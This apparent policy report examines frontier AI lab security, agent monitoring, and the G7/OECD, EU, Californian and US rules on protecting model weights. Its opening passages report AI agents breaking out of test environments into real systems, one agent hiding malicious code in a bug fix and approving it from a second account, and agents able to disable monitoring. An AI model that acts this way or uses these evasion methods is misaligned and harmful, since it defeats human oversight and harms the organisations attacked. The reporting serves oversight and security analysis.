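Claude models behaved more worryingly in tests outside the company. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that they had broken into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not find a further break-in, from January, until August.

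*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. The agent hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve its own change. The testers had removed the model's usual safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, so ordinary users would not have encountered this behaviour. The method matters for internal security because two-person control fails if one agent can operate both accounts, so a company that relies on it has to make sure the second approver is a separate person.

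Human supervision of agents is already thin. In February Anthropic reported that most of its staff automatically approved code changes and simple commands. They reviewed the remaining commands poorly because almost all were harmless, which led people to stop paying attention. Anthropic therefore uses other models to monitor the agents. For more than 90 per cent of employees, a supervising model checked at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands. Each week it flagged about 10,000 cases, which software filtered and summarised, and a researcher read about 20 of them.

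In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 invented attacks designed to be subtle, but Anthropic had not yet tested the filter that came after it. By August, Anthropic had tested the filter and found that it cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the tests it also discarded most of the real attacks that the supervisor had caught, according to thezvi. Researchers now read about 50 cases a week. Coverage ranges from every response in some common coding tools to 0.2 per cent of some other traffic, and Anthropic admits that agents have simple ways to disable the monitoring. A staff member from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

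For a security team, AI agents have advantages over human insiders. A company can put the same model through thousands of tests, record everything it does and withdraw its access immediately. Watching employees that closely would be wrong and often illegal. But a flaw in one copy of a model is probably present in every copy, and an agent has no career or freedom to lose if someone catches it.

Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for problems, including concerning behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Such a system might have caught the unmonitored agent or an engineer copying weights. It would also worsen the conflict between surveillance and whistleblowing, because it would cover far more of the staff's work. Anthropic updated its policy on reporting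 violations and protecting employees from retaliation in February 2026.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep quiet about much of this. The contractors' key, the deleted jobs and the eleven months without filters make the company look careless, which might put off customers or investors. Publishing these lapses lets other developers check for the same mistakes, which Anthropic says is part of its purpose. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

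thezvi, who was at first sceptical of the risk reports, came to value them because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have hidden. That judgement depends on an assumption that readers cannot test, namely that Anthropic has not left out the worst.

Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the August report's section on misaligned models. The review called the section candid and largely faithful, but also "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. However, the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, so it was hardly independent, and it spent 24 minutes on the task.

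Outside reviewers have had varying access. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, states that Anthropic redacts text that is commercially sensitive or would help people misuse its models, and that it asks reviewers who see the full version whether the redactions are appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text. That review was a real check, but Anthropic had limited the assessment to harm that models cause on their own, so it did not cover cases in which people intentionally do most of the damage, such as an engineer acting on a bribe.

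Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the August report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But Anthropic had judged that its models had not crossed an early-warning threshold, and METR thought they plausibly already had.

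The disagreement was about the pace of research rather than security, but it suggests how a company can misjudge itself without lying. Thresholds are vague, and the people applying them would prefer to find that the company hasn't crossed them. A security team faces the same temptation when it decides whether its own controls are strong enough. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has had the power to request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not used that power for the August report.

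METR did not inspect Anthropic's buildings, networks or staff vetting in any of its reviews. An outside team could test these without revealing any secrets. Anthropic could put a file of random numbers, as large as a real model, behind the same controls as its weights, and give the testers an ordinary engineer's credentials. Anthropic could then publish whether the testers got the file out and how long it took someone to notice.

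## What companies tell the OECD under the G7 code

Anthropic chooses what its risk reports cover, so readers cannot easily compare them with what other companies publish. The OECD, which runs the reporting scheme for the G7 code, asks the same questions of every organisation that volunteers to answer. It publishes the answers in full but does not check whether they are true.

### The questionnaire

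In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code. Their working group then asked the OECD to develop a framework for this, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and launched the framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

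The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an outside review from the Brookings Institution (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). One question covers most of action six. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, it asks how an organisation handles "operational and cyber/physical security", and then has five parts:

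1. How does the organisation assess and reduce cybersecurity risks?
2. How does it protect its most valuable secrets, and how does it store and handle weights, algorithms, servers and datasets?
3. How does it manage vulnerabilities?
4. How often does it review its security measures?
5. Does it have an insider-threat detection programme?

The OECD took most of this question's wording from the code, and the question has the same weakness as the code. Physical security appears in the opening line, but none of the five parts is specifically about it, so a company can answer them all without describing any physical safeguards. It can answer the fifth part with a single word. The OECD did not ask how many people can access the model weights or what kind of attacker the company expects to stop.

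### What the OECD checks

An organisation could file if it was based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or another country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. It did not have to be large or train its own models, and the first filers included a preparatory school in South Korea.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question, file again at least every 12 months, and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. A company can therefore answer a question with a link to its own website and pass the check if the link works.

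The OECD can ask for supporting information, which it does not publish. It can also remove an organisation from its public list for filing late, giving inaccurate information, or acting inconsistently with its report. But since the OECD does not verify the answers, somebody else would usually have to discover the inconsistency. The OECD also warns that listing a company does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code.

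### Four answers side by side

In April 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each filed a *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again in 2026, and Google apparently did too, so the 2025 answers may not match the companies' current controls. They still show what each company chose to disclose when it first answered the same questions as its rivals. The page counts below come from an annex by Bogen and colleagues.

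| | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of whole report | 10 pages | 28 pages | 60 pages | 30 pages |
| Physical security | Link only | Not mentioned | Data centres with outer and inner perimeters, time-limited entry and entry logs | "Advanced physical security" for data centres, without details |
| Protection of weights | Link only | Kept on Google's own infrastructure | Encryption, least privilege, temporary access | Access only for people whose roles require it, encryption |
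| Insider threats | Link only | A dedicated team | A named team, and red teams that assume insider access | A dedicated team, monitoring and investigations |
| Reviews of security | Link only | "Routine" | At least once a year | Continuous, with an outside audit at least once a year |
| Standards cited | None in the security answer | ISO 42001 | ISO 27001, ISO 27017, SOC 2 | "Aligned" with ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP |

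Microsoft gave the most specific answer. It described just-in-time (temporary) access and said it checks data-centre access requests for anything unusual. It also came closest of the four companies to describing a test against a bribed employee, stating that "all red team operations assume insider access", but it did not report the results.

OpenAI covered more topics than Google but often gave no details. It said it had published six measures for securing AI infrastructure, including trusted computing for AI chips and better physical security for data centres, but did not say which it had put in place. It did not describe any measures for its offices, where staff found the hidden recorder 17 months later.

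Google mostly described its central security teams, round-the-clock monitoring, and zero-trust design, in which being on the company's network is not enough to get access. When asked how often it reviews its measures, Google replied that its teams perform "routine security evaluations and audits" but gave no interval.

Anthropic answered the security question with a link to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website, which made its report the shortest of the four. Yet it later published the most about its security failures, so the length of a filing is a poor guide to how open a company is. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company can change the page behind a link. A month after filing, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop. The change would have been easy to notice if the filing had stated the earlier standard.

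Nine of the first 24 organisations to file were Japanese, including NTT, with a 12-page report, and Fujitsu, with 17 pages. Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications and IT services firms, the groups that include NTT and Fujitsu, usually treated AI as part of general risk management, with ethics committees, security protocols and legal reviews. They wrote little about problems specific to frontier models. This matters less for a company with no frontier weights to protect, but it means the large number of filings adds little evidence about how to protect such weights.

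### Which answers someone could show to be false

Much of what the companies wrote is too vague to contradict. OpenAI, for example, said it had a "robust insider threat detection program", but "robust" is vague enough to be consistent with both OpenAI's and a critic's view of how the company handled the hidden recorder.

Google's answer on insiders is more definite: it told the OECD that it had a team for insider threats. That is almost certainly true, but it does not show how far back the team searches or how often it succeeds. Google's investigators missed most of Linwei Ding's uploads.

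A few claims are specific enough to be disproved. A Microsoft engineer with permanent access to production systems would contradict the company's claim about just-in-time access, and a year without an outside audit would contradict OpenAI's report. OpenAI's statement that only people whose roles require it can open unreleased weights is also testable in principle. The former employees who complained to Reuters about broad access were talking mainly about code and research documents, so their account does not disprove OpenAI's statement.

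Outsiders usually need a whistleblower, a court case or an auditor's report to perform these tests. Claims about certificates are the easiest to check, because a separate organisation issued the certificate and a customer can ask to see it. A claim to be "aligned with" a standard is much weaker. It could describe a company that has passed an audit or one that borrowed some ideas from the standard, and no auditor can withdraw it because the company made the claim itself.

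### What general security certificates cover

Certificates are the main outside evidence in these filings, but they answer a different question from the one that matters most for model weights.

| Standard | Purpose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Managing information security across an organisation | An outside certification body |
| ISO 27017 | Extra guidance on security for cloud services | An outside auditor, usually alongside ISO 27001 |
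| SOC 2 | Reporting on a service provider's controls | An independent accounting firm |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of controls, written for US government systems | Nobody, unless another scheme requires it |
| FedRAMP | Approving cloud services for US government use | Outside assessors and the government |
| ISO 42001 | Managing the development and use of AI | An outside certification body |

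To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It assesses the risks to those parts, chooses controls to reduce them, and explains why it left other controls out. An auditor then checks whether the company has a working system for doing all this. In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its service and controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitable. A more demanding version, called Type 2, also covers whether the controls worked over several months.

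These audits can reveal that a company fails to cancel the accounts of people who leave, or never tests its backups. ISO 27001 includes background checks and secure areas in its list of possible controls, so a certificate may cover some physical and staff security.

ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports reveal little about a company's protection against a state-backed insider, partly because the company chooses what they cover. An audit of the chatbot that businesses buy might not cover the research cluster that holds an unreleased model. Unlike RAND's security levels, neither standard specifies how capable an attacker the company must withstand. A company that considers bribery by a foreign intelligence service unlikely can plan for ordinary criminals and still pass.

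Another limitation is that an audit can miss a bribed employee. Suppose staff made 4,000 requests for access to sensitive systems last year, and the auditor checks 40 of them for a manager's approval. If a bribed engineer made one of the requests, it has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample. Even if it is, the auditor would see a genuine employee with a plausible reason and a valid approval. The control would have worked as the company described, but the engineer would still have gained access to the weights.

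NIST's catalogue is closer to what a frontier developer needs. It includes insider-threat programmes and two-person approval, and the draft standard for SL5 builds on it. But users select controls to suit the system they are protecting, so OpenAI's statement that its practices are aligned with the catalogue does not show which controls it selected. Google cited an ISO 42001 certificate, but that standard is mainly about whether a company manages AI responsibly, so the certificate is not good evidence that its models are protected from theft.

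### The OECD's analysis of 20 organisations

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a working paper analysing the first reports. It covered 20 organisations and described its results as preliminary.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of its analysis, reports that organisations use several layers of security. Widely used practices included zero-trust designs, penetration tests (in which hired testers try to break in), real-time monitoring and encryption. A small number of organisations were also exploring the security problems that much more capable AI might bring. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD post about the first 19 reports, noted that cybersecurity practices often followed ISO or NIST standards. Neither the summary nor the post includes findings on guards, searches, staff vetting or insider threats, although every organisation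 had to answer a question about insiders.

The OECD (2025) announced in its press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD had not inspected any of the companies, so the evidence shows only that developers report taking such steps. If a practice appears in 15 reports, that means only that 15 organisations say they follow it.

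Other readers were more critical. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Few organisations gave figures, and most did not separate what they had already done from what they planned. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. The developers under the most public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less than others and referred readers to documents they had already published.

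Bogen and colleagues blamed the questions as well as the companies. An organisation tends to say yes when asked whether it does something. They recommended that each report show which parts an outsider has audited, who did the work, when, and what they found. This would greatly improve security reporting, because readers could at least tell an auditor's findings from the company's own description.

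### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting form on 28 May 2026, after testing it with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, companies that build applications, and companies that only use AI now get questions suited to their role. The form is simpler and more structured, takes account of AI agents, and lets organisations refer to safety tools listed in an OECD catalogue. The OECD revised it mainly to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones.

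The OECD did not mention any stricter security requirements when it announced the new version. If more structure means choosing answers from a list, a company would find it harder to avoid a direct question about background checks, but it might also choose "yes" and leave out the kind of detail that Microsoft gave in 2025. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft says it contributed to the informal task force that developed version 2.0, so at least one company that answers the questions also helped to revise them.

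The OECD still does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit, according to a warning beside its list of reports. In its next review, it will analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### Developers that have not filed

As of 30 November 2026, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI had never filed a report, although Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use the new version. No Chinese developer had filed either, and probably none could have under the original eligibility rules.

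Amazon made the same pledge in May, but its only report, dated 31 October 2025, is more than a year old. Two Japanese companies, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, also pledged but have not filed since April 2025. Under the OECD's rules, a company that misses the annual deadline can be removed from the list of participants.

Whether a company has filed a report does not show how good its security is. But Meta and xAI cannot reasonably blame their missing reports on the time required. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the first version took three to four hours to complete.

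### The case for the framework

Supporters can argue that the light burden of reporting is a strength, because a detailed audit would exclude most small companies. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by the end of November 2026, from Europe, Asia and North America. Several of the first participants said that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives, so reporting may also help a company notice that nobody is in charge of its insider-threat programme.

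The common questions also let readers make some comparisons, even when the answers are poor. Microsoft answered one question by describing its perimeters, which makes it easy to see that Google said nothing about physical security in response to the same question. Customers choosing between suppliers can use these differences to decide what to ask next. The OECD does have good reason to tell companies to leave out confidential information, which could help a thief.

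These are good arguments for having the framework but weak ones for treating it as evidence of security. Four hours is enough to collect existing policies, but not to find out whether they work. METR took three weeks to test Anthropic's agent monitoring alone.

The OECD could make the reports more informative without publishing anything very useful to a thief. It could ask when an outside team last tried to get into the offices and how many people can open the weights, a number readers could compare with RAND's limits for SL3. Participants would probably resist if others used the answers to rank them. They told the OECD that ranking could punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. For example, a company that admitted to 400 people with access would look worse than one that left the number out. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may also resist because better comparisons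 could expose gaps in their practices. The OECD has little power to insist because the scheme is voluntary, and a company that dislikes the questions can stay out, as Meta and xAI have done.

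## Laws and codes that make security a duty

Meta and xAI could ignore the OECD's questionnaire because it is voluntary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask frontier developers similar questions and fine those that don't answer. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but the US federal government relies on a voluntary agreement.

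A foreign intelligence service might bribe an engineer to steal model weights from a developer that has nothing in place to stop the theft. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on where it operates and, often, on what it has promised.

### One line in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than ten trillion trillion calculations.

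Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* has required providers of these models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The requirement is much shorter than the G7's sixth action, but it is binding.

The Act's recitals, which courts use to interpret the law but which create no duties, give more detail. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as things to secure, through measures that include "cyber and physical access controls". The G7 code lists the same four assets in almost the same words. The recital also covers accidental leaks, theft and unauthorised access. It does not mention insiders by name, but theft plainly includes an employee copying the weights without permission.

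"Adequate" is as vague here as it was in the G7 code, but a developer no longer has the final say on what it means. The Commission can disagree, and a court can settle the dispute.

### The attackers a signatory has to plan for

The EU published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025 to help companies meet these duties. Its security rules are in a chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Following the chapter helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act but is not conclusive evidence of it. A company that does not join the Code has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

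Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their defences should stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, they must consider how capable their models are and will become.

The definition of insider threats is broad. Samwald and colleagues' examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, AI models that try to copy themselves out, and accidental leaks. A company that planned only for disgruntled junior staff would therefore fall short.

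The list of attackers that every security goal must name does not include states. A company must add them only if it expects them to attack, but a frontier developer could hardly claim that it doesn't, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described themselves as targets.

Anthropic signed the Code, but its ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Many senior researchers would be in that group. Anthropic may have given the EU a broader security goal than its public standard. If not, it would have to argue that a goal covering only some insiders is enough.

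### The listed measures

An appendix sets out the minimum measures. A signatory can phase them in as its models become more capable and can replace most of them with alternatives that achieve the same aim. The last column below gives an assessment of what each measure leaves open.

| Aim | Listed measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and places that hold the weights | Copies that nobody registers |
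| Prevent copying | Controlled access, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | The alert may come after the copy |
| Protect weights in storage and use | Strong encryption, and confidential computing "as appropriate" | The company judges what is appropriate |
| Protect the machines | Entry only for staff who need it, and regular inspections for intruders and devices | How often to inspect |
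| Limit direct access | Fewer people who can reach the weights without going through hardened software | The maximum number |
| Keep out hostile recruits | Background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights | Repeat checks after hiring |
| Detect sabotage | Checks on training data for signs of tampering | Poisoned data that looks normal |
| Test staff | "Periodic personnel integrity testing" | What counts as a test |

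This is more specific than anything the G7 wrote, especially on physical security. But the appendix omits two-person control, the measure most likely to stop a bribed engineer acting alone.

The measures also focus on weights. The security commitment concerns the theft or release of a model and unauthorised access to it, so neither Linwei Ding's theft of chip designs nor the recorder in OpenAI's conference room would by itself show that a company had broken it. The recital does mention algorithms, so the Commission might argue that the Act also protects some know-how.

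The Code's requirements for outside testing are weaker for security than for model capabilities. Signatories need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and even then only "as appropriate". They must also run frequent red-team tests of networks and physical access, but their own staff may do the testing. To evaluate what a model can do, they must normally bring in outsiders.

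### What Brussels sees and the public does not

The Code's reporting rules may matter more than its list of measures. When a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report describing its Security Goal and every security measure it has implemented. It must explain how the measures meet the goal, including how closely they follow guidance such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. It must also supply any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

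Under the Code, only national security law can justify redactions in the report a company sends to the AI Office. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of its ten main controls in its public risk report, but it could not withhold them from the AI Office on commercial grounds. A company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. The AI Office is therefore much more likely than the public to notice a gap in a control, such as a two-person rule that exempts half the research staff.

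Signatories must also report serious incidents. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. A fuller report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports don't have to be public.

The Code's security commitment has a significant gap because it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is sensible for obsolete models, but open models trail closed ones by only months, so the Code may protect a model only briefly. Otherwise the commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it still covers retired models that remain more capable than the open ones.

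The second gap is that a detailed report is due only when a company puts a model on the market. The company must still describe its general approach for models it is developing or using internally. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so a detailed report on its most valuable weights may never be due.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither xAI nor Mistral had ever answered the OECD's questions, so their signatures are an advance, at least formally.

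Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Kroet (2025), it claimed that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either. All three must still comply with Article 55 if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but the Commission has to judge their security without the Code's common list of measures.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

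The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists four main powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026: to demand documents and information (Article 91), to evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), to order a company to take corrective measures (Article 93) and to impose fines (Article 101).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

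The unit that evaluates models under the EU AI Act had only 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is enough people to read every security report the unit receives, but too few to spend weeks testing each company's defences.

The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This helps when an executive is dishonest, because an engineer can now report a security failure to someone who does not answer to the company. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. EU whistleblower law also applies.

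### The first requests and the dispute over testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether companies protected their models' physical infrastructure and how they stopped "humans or AI" from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

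That is close to what the OECD asked in 2025, but Euractiv reported that the Commission can issue a second request and then a fine if a company does not reply. Replying with a link to a website would therefore be risky.

By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered three outside organisations' systems. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The first topic of the Commission's requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot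 escape.

Lawyers suggested in The Next Web that the Commission may have no case. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. If the exemption covers a model that escapes during testing, it may also cover one that a bribed engineer steals before release, when the weights are most valuable.

The Commission can reply that the recital calls for protection along the "entire model lifecycle", where appropriate, and that signatories of the Code have accepted that this includes development before a model goes on sale. Once a model is on the market, the Code's rules also extend to its other versions, including those without safeguards. These arguments are good for an unfiltered copy of a model already on sale, but weaker for a separate model that a company keeps to itself. A recital also cannot override an exemption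 in the law's main text.

The Commission had not opened a formal case by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office was preparing proceedings against both companies and might open them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The cases would concern models escaping containment, but the Code treats both models and people as insider threats, so a finding that weak containment breaks Article 55 would make weak defences against human insiders harder to excuse.

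### Would the developer be in breach in Europe?

A developer with no real defences against insiders would probably breach Article 55, because protection is hard to call adequate if any engineer could steal the weights. A signatory to the Code would also have failed to meet its requirements on background checks, alerts and limited access.

By contrast, a developer with all the usual defences would probably not be in breach just because a foreign intelligence service could still defeat them. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a model to be impossible to steal. Signatories to the Code only have to keep the risk "acceptable", by criteria they largely write themselves. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and a regulator will hesitate to punish one company for a weakness common to all developers.

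The Commission could still reasonably demand what is feasible. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to often adopt at least the state of the art, and RAND already considered most of its urgent measures feasible in 2024. A developer that lacks two-person control over copies of its weights would therefore have a weak defence, even though the Code does not list that measure.

### California and New York

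California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's main duties, including this one, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the company secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

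SB 53 covers insiders through the phrase "internal or external", and sabotage as well as theft through the word "modification". But it only requires a company to describe its approach. It sets no minimum standard and allows redactions to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. A company can cover the European rules in the same document, and METR (2025) has published a reference framework that marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53.

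New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with California's approach and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

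| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty on weights | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
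| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No separate protection in the act |

California's definition of an incident considerably weakens its reporting rule. Stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. If a bribed engineer gave a complete model to a foreign intelligence service and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California on that ground. A signatory to the EU's code of practice would have to report it within five days. Harm from a stolen model may come months later and in another country, too late for a warning to help and perhaps impossible to trace to the theft.

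California's whistleblower protection is also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A security engineer might qualify, but a researcher who notices that hundreds of colleagues can access the model weights probably would not. That researcher would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

In California, lacking defences against a state-backed insider would not by itself put a developer in breach, but promising such defences in its framework and not building them would, as would making misleading statements about how well it followed the framework. New York's amended law should have the same effect from January 2027. Anthropic is therefore legally safer publicly saying that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders than it would be promising to stop every attacker.

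This usefully rewards honesty, but it also rewards companies for promising less. A company can reduce its legal risk by rewriting its framework instead of improving its security, provided it publishes and explains the change. A change like Anthropic's narrowing of its insider standard in May 2025 would be lawful in California today if the company followed that procedure.

Federal politicians have tried to limit such state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

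### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). According to Reuters, the White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, saying that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

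The accord covers Meta, which did not sign the European Code. An outside auditor would also check the companies' own accounts, most of which have not been independently verified.

The standards due in January will largely determine whether the audits cover theft and insiders. An internal control is any check a company uses to make sure its rules work. The term could include approval by a second person before anyone copies the weights, or only the records of safety tests. A safety team that studies how models behave may have no authority over badges, hiring or encryption keys. If the standards leave out those areas, a company could pass its audit with no defence against a bribed engineer.

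For now, a court would not find such a developer in breach of the accord, because the commitments are voluntary and the standards that might define a failure do not exist yet. The government could still embarrass the company or favour its competitors for contracts, which may be a stronger incentive than California's $1 million fine.

### Bills in Congress

None of the main federal bills was law as of 4 December 2026. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million. Daily penalties would matter for security because missing access controls tend to persist until someone pays to fix them.

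Other proposals focus on dangerous models reaching the public. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator without binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the policy newsletter Transformer. Approval before release does little against theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training produces them, and a model kept inside the company would never need approval.

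The draft SAFE AI Act would address the problem more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They could ask how many people have access to the weights, and they could watch someone try to copy them. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

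## Outside scores of the companies' security

No government evaluators yet work inside AI companies to observe how staff handle model weights, so outsiders have to judge security from company publications, accounts given to journalists, and what ethical hackers manage to break into. Most published scores use only the companies' own documents.

### The 2025 study of the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the pledge in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and gave each company one point or zero on each indicator. Three indicators concern model weights: cybersecurity practices for the weights, an insider-threat detection programme, and access limited to staff whose jobs require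 it.

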